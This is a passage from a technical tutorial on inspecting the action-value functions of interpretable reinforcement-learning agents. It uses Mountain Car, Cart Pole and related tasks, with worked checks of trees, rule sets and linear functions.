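Some programs grow one tree that takes the action as an additional input. To choose an action, the program runs the state through the tree once for each action and compares the resulting values. If the path for a state never tests the action, every action reaches the same leaf and gets the same value. The choice then depends on the program's tie-breaking rule. Many programs take the first action in the list, which in Gymnasium's Mountain Car is "accelerate left". A developer watching the agent would see it always accelerate left in states that reach that leaf, and might mistake this for a learned strategy.

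Trees that choose splits to reduce variance are prone to leaving out the action. In Mountain Car, the predicted return depends heavily on the car's position and velocity, while the values of the three actions are often nearly tied. The algorithm therefore splits on position and velocity first, and it may reach its size limit before a split on the action becomes worthwhile.

A path can also test the action and still leave a tie. The test "action number below 1.5" separates accelerating right (2) from the other two actions (0 and 1), which remain tied. If their shared value is the higher one, the tie-breaking rule chooses between them. For this kind of tree, the reader should therefore also write down which leaf each action reaches in each region of states, and mark the regions where two or more of the best actions share a leaf.

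### When each action has its own tree

Other programs grow a separate tree for each action. The trees usually have different splits, so the reader can't compare them leaf by leaf. Suppose an agent for Mountain Car has these two trees (leaving out "do nothing"):

- Accelerate left: -20 if velocity is below 0, otherwise -26.
- Accelerate right: -18 if position is below -0.7. Otherwise, -27 if velocity is below 0.01 and -19 if it is 0.01 or more.

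The reader has to overlay the two trees. With two features, this is easiest to do by drawing the thresholds from both trees on a plot of position and velocity, then looking up each tree's value in each region.

| Position | Velocity | Accelerate left | Accelerate right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below -0.7 | Below 0 | -20 | -18 | Right |
| Below -0.7 | 0 or more | -26 | -18 | Right |
| -0.7 or more | Below 0 | -20 | -27 | Left |
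| -0.7 or more | 0 to 0.01 | -26 | -27 | Left |
| -0.7 or more | 0.01 or more | -26 | -19 | Right |

The region in the fourth row is the overlap between a leaf of one tree and a leaf of the other, so neither tree shows it alone. In this region the agent accelerates left even though the car is moving slowly to the right, because two rough averages differ by 1. A person who read the trees separately would probably miss this.

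The number of overlaps between leaves of different trees can grow quickly. A tree with two leaves and a tree with three give at most six combinations, one of which is impossible here. Three trees with ten leaves each give up to a thousand, though most are usually empty. With more than two features, it is safer to list the possible regions with a short program.

### Adding up rules

A tree can also be one term in a sum. In an early example, *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains* (2016) built an action-value function in rounds, each of which fitted a new model, such as a regression tree, to the remaining errors. A leaf value of -3 in the tenth tree is a correction to the sum of the first nine, so it can't be read as a prediction.

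An additive rule set has the same structure with simpler parts. Each rule has a weight and a condition of one or more threshold tests. If the condition holds, the program adds the weight to the action's value. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (AAMAS 2025), Yang, Yang and colleagues trained agents with a separate set of rules for each action. They compared agents using ten rules per action with standard methods, including a Q-table, which stores one value for every state and action. The comparison covered seven small tasks, with results averaged over ten runs. In three of the tasks, the agent is a postman collecting and delivering items on a grid.

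| Task | Rule sets | Deep Q-network | Q-table | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | -147.65 | -147.51 | -148.99 | -150.4 |
| Cliff Walk | -13.00 | -13.00 | -13.00 | -101.31 |
| Taxi | -21.49 | 3.27 | 10.60 | -64.14 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.25 | 22.95 | 34.83 | 24.52 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.51 | 33.84 | 35.75 | -58.11 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.60 | 27.26 | 28.23 | -91.58 |

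On Mountain Car, the rule sets and the deep Q-network differed by only 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 10 for each. On Taxi, the rule sets did much worse than the deep Q-network and the Q-table. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. A good move in Taxi depends on the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination together, and ten rules can't cover many combinations of these.

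The best number of rules can depend on how performance is measured. In tests on Mountain Car with 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules per action, 10 gave the best average reward, but 50 gave the highest share of episodes in which the car reached the flag. A developer who cares most about reliability would therefore have 150 rules to read across the three actions, instead of 30.

*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, instead uses rules to choose the action and a neural network to estimate the value. A person can still read how such an agent chooses actions, but can no longer read how it predicts returns.

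Rules look easier to read than trees because each one is a complete sentence, but a rule can mislead when read alone. One of the Blackjack rules subtracts 0.538 from the value of sticking (taking no more cards) when the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has 20 or less. Yang and colleagues explain it as a warning against sticking on 20, but the condition also covers every weaker hand, and another rule adds 0.349 for sticking when the player has 20 or more. Together the two rules subtract 0.189 for a hand of 20 and 0.538 for a hand of 15, so they mostly count against sticking on weak hands. The write-up also gives the weight of one rule for taking another card as 1.107 in the text and 0.107 in the figure, so weights should come from the program itself.

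### One Mountain Car state

The rule with the largest weight in the published Mountain Car agent subtracts 28.2 from the value of accelerating right when the velocity is zero or negative. Taken alone, it appears to almost entirely prevent the agent from accelerating right in half of all states, including every starting state. Yang and colleagues explain that accelerating right would slow a car that is moving left and needs to build momentum.

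To see what the rule does, take a car at rest at position -0.5, near the bottom of the valley. The paper's figure lists 18 rules: seven for accelerating left, four for doing nothing and seven for accelerating right. The text spells out the conditions of six of them, and three of those six hold in this state:

- Accelerating left loses 8.350, because the velocity is between -0.006 and 0.009.
- Doing nothing loses 5.777, because the velocity is between -0.007 and 0.007.
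- Accelerating right loses 28.200, because the velocity is not above 0.

The other twelve rules can be handled by bounding each action's value. Of these rules' weights, the upper bound includes only the positive ones and the lower bound includes only the negative ones.

| Action | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate left | -18.39 | -6.96 |
| Do nothing | -8.78 | -5.78 |
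| Accelerate right | -62.28 | -20.08 |

Accelerating right has the lowest value of the three actions whichever of the twelve rules hold, because its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of either alternative. Choosing between the other two actions requires checking the remaining conditions. Comparing the ranges of possible values can quickly rule out an action in a long list of rules.

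The -28.2 means little by itself because the alternatives also lose value. These three rules give a lead of 19.85 over accelerating left. Two other rules for accelerating right have positive weights, 6.464 and 1.654, and could offset up to 8.1 of the loss. The rule with the larger weight has two velocity thresholds that both round to zero, so it applies only when the car is almost at rest.

The list also has no constant term. If no rule for an action holds, its predicted value is 0, which in Mountain Car would mean that the car had already arrived. Some rules must therefore have large negative weights to bring the predictions down to a plausible level, and a rule that covers half of all states provides much of that reduction. Finally, the weights depend on one another. The fitting method, which Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive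 Rule Ensembles*, recalculates every weight when it adds a rule. With different rules in the list, the same condition could have had a weight of -15.

Adding up the rules can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the explanation of a single rule. One example is a car at rest at position 0.45, just short of the flag. The value of accelerating right is still at most -20.08. The value of accelerating left is now at least -15.27, because a rule adds 3.124 at positions of -0.346 or more, and the value of doing nothing is at least -8.78. The agent therefore never accelerates right there, and the car rolls back down the hill. The momentum argument holds in the valley but fails here, because the slope is gentle enough that, by Gymnasium's equations, a car at full throttle to the right would reach the flag in 14 steps. The fault wouldn't affect most episodes, since a car that gets this far is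 normally still moving right, but a car that stalled just below the flag would have to make another run at it.

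## Comparing predicted action values on chosen states

An engineer can also inspect an action-value function by entering chosen states and comparing the values it predicts for each action. This works for a linear function, a tree or a set of rules (after adding up the values of the rules that hold), and also for a neural network that nobody can read. The engineer can then check the predicted values against the physics of the task or a test run.

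### Choosing the states

Ordinary test episodes already cover the states that the agent visits often, so hand-picked states are most useful where episodes seldom go.

| Kind of state | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At rest at -0.6, -0.5 and -0.4 | All features at 0, then each at 0.05 and -0.05 |
| Edge of the range | Position -1.2, velocity 0.07 or -0.07 | Cart at 2.3 or -2.3 |
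| Near-failure | At rest at 0.45, just short of the flag | Pole leaning 0.2 radians and still falling |
| Seldom seen in training | Rolling left, high on the right-hand hill | Pole upright, cart near the end of the track |

A developer can find the last kind by logging the training states and counting the visits to each leaf or grid cell. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) prints such counts next to the action values of a small controller that decides when a cheap language model should ask a stronger one for advice. The controller has 24 states and two actions, so its whole action-value function fits in a table. In a state with no visits, the two actions tie and the program doesn't ask for advice. The counts show the reader that this is only a default.

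### Rankings, gaps and sweeps

For each state, the reader sorts the actions by predicted value and computes the action gap, the difference between the top two values. The ranking shows which action the agent will take, and the gap shows how large the prediction errors can be before another action could be better. If every predicted value is within 2 of its true value, the top action is the best one wherever the gap exceeds 4.

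A small gap between action values isn't necessarily a bad sign, because it has to be judged against how much a single step can change. In *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the action values of a simulated car at four moments of a lane change. The gaps were between 0.001 and 0.010, while the penalty for a collision was 10. But each step lasted only 16 milliseconds, and a car that doesn't brake at one step can usually still brake at the next.

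A sweep varies one feature across its range while the others stay fixed. These are three sweeps of the invented Cart Pole tree from the section on trees:

| Swept feature | Other features | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position, -2.4 to 2.4 | Angle 0.1, rest 0 | 77, then 22 from 1.8 | 83, then 31 from 1.8 |
| Cart position, -2.4 to 2.4 | All 0 | 84 throughout | 79 throughout |
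| Angular velocity, -1 to 1 | All 0 | 84, then 76 from 0.3 | 79, then 81 from 0.3 |

In the first sweep, the split on cart position changes the action values but not their ranking. The second sweep also varies cart position, but the values stay the same because, when the pole is upright, the tree reaches a leaf without testing position. A reader who ran only the second sweep would conclude that position has no effect on the predictions. For a tree, a sweep is therefore worth repeating with the other features at several settings. One sweep is enough for a linear function, since a feature changes the difference between two actions' values at the same rate everywhere. In the third sweep, the choice changes from left to right at 0.3.

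When a feature has only two values, sweeping it means flipping it once. *Breaking Habits*, a 2025 paper on agents that ignore useful information, gave a maze agent the same observations twice, once with a signal bit reversed, and measured how much its action probabilities changed in each square.

A reviewer can also hold the state fixed and vary the action. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) took camera images from a small self-driving car and computed the values of many steering commands for each. Commands that led into an obstacle had very low values. In one image, going left had a higher value than the shorter route on the right, which led through tall grass that slows the car. These are good signs, but a few sample images can't rule out faults elsewhere.

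### Checking the bounds

With a reward of -1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the worst possible return in Mountain Car belongs to a car that never arrives:

-1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − … = -1 / (1 − 0.99) = -100

No reward is positive, so no return can exceed 0. An action value below -100 or above 0 is therefore wrong, whatever the policy.

This check can cover every state if the action-value function is linear or a decision tree. A linear function over a rectangle has its highest and lowest values at the corners, so for Mountain Car it is enough to check the three actions at the four corners of the state space. For a tree, the reader checks every leaf.

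The physics often gives tighter limits. A car at position -0.5 is 1.0 from the flag and can move at most 0.07 per step. It needs at least 15 steps to get there, so its action values can't be above about -14.

A function can pass the general check and still be badly wrong. The made-up linear function from the section on coefficients (-50 + 10 × position, plus or minus 200 × velocity) has values between -76 and -30, well within the bounds. At position 0.49 and velocity 0.07, it gives -31.1 for accelerating right and -59.1 for accelerating left. The car reaches the flag on the next step whichever action it takes, so both values should be -1 and the action gap should be 0 rather than 28.

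Impossible values are common during training. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the cause with a classic example of two states that share one coefficient, w. Their features are 1 and 2, so their predicted values are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. The first state leads to the second, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the first state's target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. This is further from zero than its current estimate, w, unless w is already 0. If the agent updates only the first state, with a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and goes from 1 to over 100 in 50 updates.

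In one study, researchers trained neural networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between -1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so every true action value had to lie between -100 and 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs had predicted values outside that range at some point. These values often passed a million and later came back into range. Runs with impossible values tended to play worse, but some runs with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, apparently because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

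The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes this kind of divergence as a risk. The check is still necessary for linear Q-learning, even though Liu and colleagues proved that the coefficients approach a bounded set, because that set can include coefficients that give values far outside the range of possible returns.

### Checking mirror images

The physics of Cart Pole is the same in both directions, so pushing right in a state s should be worth the same as pushing left in −s, the state with the signs of all four features reversed. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) opens with this example and points out that a learned model of the cart may be good on one side of the track and very poor on the other.

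For a linear function, the reader can do the whole check on the coefficients. The difference that should be zero is

Q(s, right) − Q(−s, left) = (b_right − b_left) + (w_right + w_left) · s

where w · s means each coefficient times its feature, added up. The two constants must therefore be equal, and each feature's two coefficients must add up to zero. Only unequal constants affect the agent's choices. Suppose the constant for pushing right is 2 higher, and the angle coefficients are 50 for right and -50 for left. With the other features at 0, the agent then switches direction when the pole leans 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) to the left, instead of when it is upright. If a feature's coefficients don't add up to zero, the excess belongs to the shared part of the function and distorts only the predictions.

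For the Cart Pole tree, the reader compares pairs of states:

| State | Value of pushing right | Value of pushing left in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Angle 0.1, rest 0 | 83 | 84 |
| Angle 0.1, cart position 2.0, rest 0 | 31 | 84 |

The two values in the first pair agree well. Those in the second differ by 53, because the tree splits near the right-hand end of the track but not near the left-hand end.

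A more serious problem appears at angle 0.1 and angular velocity -0.35, where the agent pushes right. It also pushes right in the mirror-image state, with angle -0.1 and angular velocity 0.35. By symmetry, the best actions in these two states are opposites, so unless the two actions are equal in value, one of the choices is wrong, though this check can't show which one.

The state with all features at 0 is its own mirror image, so both actions are equally good there, but the tree gives them values of 84 and 79. These values are averages over the many states in the same leaf, and the pole leans left in most of them, so the gap of 5 doesn't apply to every state in the leaf.

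Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They check a relation between two outputs without knowing the correct value of either. For example, a factorial program's output for n + 1 must be n + 1 times its output for n. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives this example and adapts the approach to agents.

Testers can also check other relations. For example, an agent that can balance a pole from one starting state should also be able to balance it from the same state with the pole closer to vertical. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, used this test to find more than 100 failures in a trained Cart Pole agent, typically at larger or negative starting angles and positions.

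A symmetry check won't catch an agent that always pushes the wrong way, because its choices are still symmetric. The check also doesn't apply to Mountain Car, where only one of the hills has a flag. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) found in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* that neural networks trained to learn action values tended to represent equivalent states alike, while networks trained with PPO grouped states by the action to take.

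### Comparing predictions with measured returns

The most direct way to check a predicted action value is to compare it with the discounted return the agent actually gets. To measure that return, the developer starts the simulator in the chosen state, takes the chosen action, then follows the greedy policy and adds up the discounted rewards. Mountain Car and Cart Pole have no randomness after the start, so one run per state and action is enough. In tasks with random events, the developer has to average several runs.

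Action values in Mountain Car are easier to judge when converted into steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that arrives after n steps has a return of -100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is -70 for 120 steps. At position -0.5 and velocity 0.02, the made-up linear function gives -51 for pushing right and -59 for pushing left, which correspond to about 71 and 89 steps. One wrong push should not delay the car by 18 steps, so the gap looks too large even without running the simulator.

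Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built this check into training in the 1990s. They had found that learning from predictions could fail on very easy tasks. In one, an agent crossed a square to reach a corner, and the true cost of every state was a linear function of its two coordinates. Linear regression took more than 500 rounds to find the right answer. Quadratic regression always fitted the data more closely, but its errors grew each round until the policy led away from the goal. Boyan and Moore therefore accepted a state's predicted cost only after a simulated run with the greedy policy had achieved it. This gave near-optimal policies on every task where they tried it, including a car on a hill.

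In reply, Sutton (1995) showed that the failures were avoidable by succeeding on the same control tasks with a function made of many small overlapping cells.

Without a simulator that can start in any state, one can use the random choices a controller made during training, as Sowietzki and colleagues did. In each state, they compared the outcomes with and without advice, giving more weight to choices that had been less likely. Of 35 estimated effects, 11 were clearly different from zero, and 8 of those favored the action with the higher value in the table. The other three were in the middle of tasks, where they measured whether the next step ran without an error. The table predicts success on the whole task, so its values can differ from the measured effects without either being wrong.

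When predictions and measurements disagree, the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. In *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL*, a 2026 paper with an inventory-management task, the learned values had the right shape but were about 0.1 too high everywhere, a shift that changes no decisions. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on a teaching tool, compared learned values with exact ones in a small grid world. Over ten training runs, the largest error in a state's value averaged 0.34, but the greedy action was almost always optimal. When several actions tied for best, the comparison counted any of them as correct, which matters in a grid because two routes are often the same length.

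### When the values are absurd and the choices are sound

A linear function for Cart Pole can be badly wrong about returns and still choose well. If it passes the symmetry check, it must have this form:

Q(s, right) = c + w · s

Q(s, left) = c − w · s

The agent pushes right when w · s is positive and left when it is negative, so the value of its best action is c + |w · s|. This is never less than c, and it equals c when all the features are 0. The function therefore gives its lowest value to the perfectly balanced pole, which is the best state in the task.

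Suppose c is 80, the angle coefficient is 40 and the angular-velocity coefficient is 10, and the cart is at rest in the middle of the track. These are the predictions for a discount factor of 0.99:

| Pole | Push left | Push right | True value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and still | 80 | 80 | Close to 100 for a good agent |
| Leaning 0.2 to the right, falling at 1 radian per second | 62 | 98 | 1 |

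In the second state, the pole will pass the 12-degree limit on the next step whatever the agent does, so the prediction of 98 is too high. The prediction is still within the bounds and the function is exactly symmetric, so the error shows up only when the prediction is compared with the measured return. Despite the error, the agent correctly pushes right when the pole is leaning and falling to the right.

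More training can't fix the values, because no linear function for two actions can give a balanced pole a higher value than both a pole leaning left and one leaning right. Along any straight line through the space of states, each action's value is a straight line, and the higher of two straight lines can form a V but never a peak. Adding the square of the angle as a feature, with the same negative coefficient for both actions, would allow a peak without changing which action the agent chooses.

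The bad values are harmless after training if the agent only uses them to pick the action with the highest value. But a safety system that hands control to a person whenever the best predicted value drops below 85 will interrupt while the pole is balanced and won't step in when it falls.

### The Racetrack study

In 2022, Groß, Klauck and colleagues made the most detailed early attempt to inspect an agent this way. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* shows neural networks' action values for thousands of states at once on a map. In Racetrack, a car on a grid has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step it can accelerate in one of eight directions or keep its velocity, but the road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes fails.

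The user selects positions and velocities, and the program draws a small symbol for each combination. The simplest symbol shows only the chosen action. The most detailed has a ring for keeping the same velocity and eight spikes for the accelerations, with size and colour showing the action values. The user can also run the policy from any state and watch what happens. The program took 3.2 seconds to compute the values of ten networks in about 730,000 cases.

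Rewards and all possible returns in this task lay between -100 and 100. The networks predicted values from slightly above 100 down to -1,500 or lower. By default, the program drew every value below -100 as if it were -100. This keeps the colours readable but hides the impossible predictions below -100, so a developer should check that predictions are within bounds before drawing anything.

Twenty people who already knew about neural networks and action policies took part in a user study with four tasks:

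1. They looked for weak or dangerous regions in single policies and answered multiple-choice questions, 84% of them correctly.
2. They compared several policies. Where extra training had made a policy worse, they identified 80% of the regions suggested to them, and 95% of their answers were correct when they had to find such regions themselves. Asked for the best of nine discount factors, 81% picked one of the two good ones.
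3. They rated the symbols. Just over half preferred the simplest one, and 30%, mostly the more experienced, preferred the most detailed.
4. They rated the program's usability. The answers were mostly positive, but stacks of symbols for several policies were hard to read.

The participants could evidently use the drawings after an hour or two of practice. But the study had no comparison group using other tools, so it doesn't show how much the drawings helped.

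Groß and colleagues also found a fault themselves. On one map, a network near the end of its training stood still in several places where an earlier version had driven towards the goal. The action values there had hardly changed, but they were so close together that a slight change gave the wrong action the highest value.

The same comparison works on a linear function or a tree, because it uses only the action values. Because both are readable, the developer can also trace a strange value back to a coefficient or a leaf. In the later survey, Saulières lists five visual toolkits, including PolicyExplainer, which displays the action values of particular states and answers questions such as "Why not this action?" in terms of the features. The 24-state tables of Sowietzki and colleagues are a more recent example and are small enough to read without special software.

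### Outside the training data

Suppose the training data for Cart Pole contained angular velocities between -1 and 1, and a gust of wind after deployment produces a value of 5. With the other features at 0, the linear function above gives a best action value of 80 + 10 × 5 = 130, although no return can exceed 100. The action gap also grows, from 20 at an angular velocity of 1 to 100 at 5, so the agent's choice looks more certain in states far outside the training data.

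A tree with constant leaves, by contrast, predicts the same values for every state that reaches a given leaf. In the Cart Pole tree, an upright pole turning at 0.3, 5 or 50 radians per second reaches the same leaf, with values of 76 and 81 for the two actions. Because these values are always plausible, the bounds check can't detect that a state is unfamiliar. If the leaves hold small linear functions instead, the values again grow without limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) also contrasts the flat predictions of constant leaves with the overconfident ones of linear models, and proposes a tree whose stated uncertainty increases away from the data.

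Neither behaviour is safer in general. Both functions give pushing right the higher value when the pole is falling quickly to the right, which is probably correct. Unfamiliar states may also lie inside the normal range of every feature. In the inventory task, when exploration reached only one corner of the state space, the estimates were accurate there and unreliable elsewhere. A developer can guard against this by storing the number of training visits with each leaf or grid cell and checking that number before relying on a value from that region.

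## Features the agent ignores, and when that is a fault

An agent ignores a feature if changing that feature alone never changes its action. A linear agent ignores a feature when its coefficient is the same for every action. A tree agent ignores a feature when no path tests it or when the splits on it don't change the best action. For example, in a Cart Pole tree from *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), both action values are lower near the right end of the track, but the agent still pushes right there when the pole leans right. Whether ignoring a feature is a fault depends on why the agent ignores it and what the task requires.

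### Four reasons for ignoring a feature

**The feature is missing from the state.** Suppose a Mountain Car agent receives the car's position but not its velocity. At position -0.5 the car may be rolling left or right, and the agent has to treat both cases alike. Its coefficients may look sensible, because the problem is in the state it receives. An analyst can find the problem by comparing the list of features with a list of everything that affects the task. Mountain Car also has no randomness after the start, so if the same state and action lead to two different next states in the logs, the state is missing something.

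**An agent may ignore a feature that stayed near zero during training.** The linear update multiplies each error by the feature's value, so the feature's coefficient hardly changes. While a cart stays within 0.05 of the middle of the track, for example, each update changes the position coefficient by at most a twentieth as much as the constant term. An analyst would see a narrow range of positions in the logs and a position coefficient close to its starting value. That coefficient may change with longer training or a different random seed.

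**The functional form can't represent the effect.** Suppose a cart should brake near both ends of a track and coast in the middle. Braking is worth 1 more than coasting at positions -2 and 2, and 1 less at position 0. The least-squares line fitted to those three points has a slope of zero and a height of 1/3, so the agent brakes everywhere, though position alone determines the right action. More data of the same kind won't change the slope. A pattern in the errors can reveal this fault. Here the predictions are too low at the ends and too high in the middle. A tree with too few leaves can fail in a similar way.

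**The best policy doesn't need the feature.** The agent then still ignores the feature after training on a wide range of states with a more flexible function, and the physics or rules of the task explain why. If Cart Pole had an endless track, for example, the cart's position would not affect the best action.

A zero coefficient for the same feature can be correct in one task and a fault in another. For example, Mountain Car and Cart Pole each have a simple policy that ignores position, but ignoring it has very different consequences in the two tasks.

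### Mountain Car: pushing in the direction of motion

Accelerating in the direction of motion, as the made-up linear agent in the section on coefficients does, works because it keeps adding energy. Define the car's energy as

energy = ½ × velocity² + (0.0025 / 3) × sin(3 × position)

The first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy of height. On a slope, gravity only converts one into the other. The engine changes the total by about

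0.001 × (action − 1) × velocity

per step. If the engine pushes in the direction of motion, this is always positive, and it adds up to 0.001 for every unit of track the car covers in either direction. A car at rest at -0.5 needs about 0.0017 more energy to reach the flag, so it has to cover about 1.7 units of track. The direct route is only 1.0 long. Rocking back and forth supplies the rest, and the agent doesn't need to know where the car is. The wall on the left takes away all the car's speed, but a car starting from rest at the wall is high enough to reach the flag in one run.

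This policy is good but not optimal, although *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a version of it optimal that acts randomly when velocity is zero. In *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) calculated a near-optimal policy on a fine grid of positions and velocities, and its average return was about -96. By Gymnasium's equations, a car that starts at -0.5 under a policy that ignores position takes 120 to 125 steps if its first push is to the right, and about 165 if its first push is to the left.

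In the slower run, the car first swings left, then climbs the right-hand hill to about 0.27, runs out of speed and rolls back. An agent that used position could have turned around earlier. The best policy that Bishop and colleagues evolved has just three rules and averaged -96.17. One of its rules is to push right on the steep lower part of the right-hand hill only when the velocity is very high.

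At zero velocity, the tie-breaking rule determines the action. If the program does nothing, a car at rest exactly on the valley floor, at about -0.524, stays there for all 200 steps. Anywhere else in the starting range, the slope starts the car rolling, and the policy then controls it. If the program always pushes right at zero velocity, the engine and the slope cancel at about -0.386, and if it always pushes left, they cancel at about -0.661. Both points lie just outside the starting range, and a car would get stuck only if it were at rest exactly at one of them. A random action at zero velocity frees the car in all three places.

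The standstill becomes a fault when a tree has a leaf for velocities near zero. Suppose the agent does nothing whenever the velocity is between -0.001 and 0.001. A car that starts within about 0.012 of the valley floor rocks so gently that its velocity never leaves that range, so the engine never turns on. That would happen in about 12% of episodes. A reader who finds such a leaf should therefore check the width of the range as well as the action.

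### Cart Pole: balancing the pole and losing the cart

OCaml's *package fehu*, a reinforcement-learning library, lists the constants of Gymnasium's Cart Pole: a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, gravity of 9.8, a force of 10 and steps of 0.02 seconds. For small angles, the equations of motion are then approximately

angular acceleration = 15.8 × angle − 1.46 × force

cart acceleration = 0.98 × force − 0.72 × angle

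Neither equation contains the cart's position or velocity. Suppose an agent uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and applies

force = 20 × angle + 5 × angular velocity

Substituting this into the first equation gives

angular acceleration = −13.5 × angle − 7.3 × angular velocity

Both signs are negative, so the pole returns to upright and stays there. For the cart, eliminating the force from the original two equations gives

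cart acceleration = 9.8 × angle − 0.67 × angular acceleration

Once the pole is upright and still, the cart stops accelerating but usually keeps moving, because it had to move to catch the pole and the track is frictionless. Nothing in the agent's formula slows the cart down or brings it back.

If the pole starts with a lean of 0.05 radians to the right and everything else is zero, the cart ends up moving right at about 0.27 units per second. It reaches the end of the track after about 9.3 seconds, or 465 steps. With a lean of 0.02, it takes more than 1,100 steps. (Gymnasium's agent can only push at full force in one direction or the other, so in practice it alternates, and the average push plays the part of the force in these equations.)

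Within Gymnasium's starting range, this agent's final speed can't exceed about 0.39 units per second. In the old 200-step version, which lasts four seconds, the cart would therefore travel at most about 1.6 units, and every episode would get a perfect score. In the 500-step version, the agent would fail from the less favourable starts. With no step limit, it would almost always fail eventually. *Introduction to OpenAI's Gym* (2018), a blog post, points out that an agent can fail one step after the limit and still count as having solved the task.

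Discounting also hides the drift during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never fails has a return of 100 and one that fails after 465 steps has a return of 99.1, so Q-learning gets very little training signal in favor of the agent that never fails.

Trained agents do learn to ignore position. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees directly as policies, with an action in each leaf. Their published Cart Pole tree has four leaves and tests only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Trees of up to 16 leaves averaged 493.75 out of 500, and four leaves were enough for a near-optimal score. They also trained trees on a harder version with much the same cart and pole, but in which the pole starts hanging down and the reward, unlike in the first task, depends partly on how close the cart is to the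 centre. The first splits in this version are on cart position, at -0.897 and 0.912, and beyond those points the agent usually pushes the cart back towards the middle.

*Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) changed the ordinary balancing task in two ways that address the drift. It allowed training episodes of up to 4,000 steps and gave a reward of 0 instead of 1 whenever the cart was more than 0.1 from the centre. The trained agent kept the cart within bounds, though its test lasted only 500 steps.

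A perfect score can also hide a fault in a feature that the agent does use. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) presents a one-line formula for Cart Pole and notes that it omits the cart's velocity. The formula scored a perfect 200 in every test, and the cart positions used to scale its inputs run only from -0.91 to 1.37. With the cart at 1.0 and the pole leaning 0.05 radians to the left and falling left at 0.4 radians per second, the printed formula pushes right, although the paper says it always pushes left when the pole is falling left. Here, how the formula uses position is a more immediate concern than the missing velocity.

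### Blind spots from missing features

If a feature is missing from the state, more training on that state can't teach the agent to use it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent whose simulator contains no ambulances. On a real road the agent can't tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so it confidently drives on instead of pulling over. The paper calls a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent.

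Their method asks an oracle, a person or a better-equipped agent that sees the full state, for a limited amount of feedback. The oracle can judge the agent's actions directly, demonstrate the task, or watch the agent and correct it when it does something unacceptable. The resulting labels are unreliable in two ways:

- A "safe" label proves little. The agent's action may be fine with no ambulance present and dangerous with one, and the agent records both under the same state. One "unacceptable" label, however, is enough to make the state a blind spot.
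- In a demonstration, the oracle may choose a different action from the agent's even though both are acceptable. The agent then records a possible blind spot where there is none.

The method therefore estimates how often each kind of label is wrong, uses those error rates to re-estimate which states are blind spots, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It then trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict blind spots in states that the oracle never judged. Blind spots are rare, so the method repeats examples of them in the training data and afterwards adjusts the threshold for flagging a state. When the agent runs, it asks for help in any state that the forest flags.

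Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple games with a simulated oracle. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and its state contains the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In the "real" version of the game, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. The agent can't see whether a fruit is bad. The table gives the scores for predicting blind spots in states without feedback. A perfect score is 1, and both missed blind spots and false alarms lower it. The strict oracle accepts only the best action, while the lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

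| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The oracle's own action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, then judgements | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random states gave the best results, but people can't easily give feedback that way. Demonstrations did badly with the lenient oracle because a skilled player avoids bad fruit, so the data include few of the states where the agent gets into trouble. Corrections cover more of those states because they come from the agent's own path.

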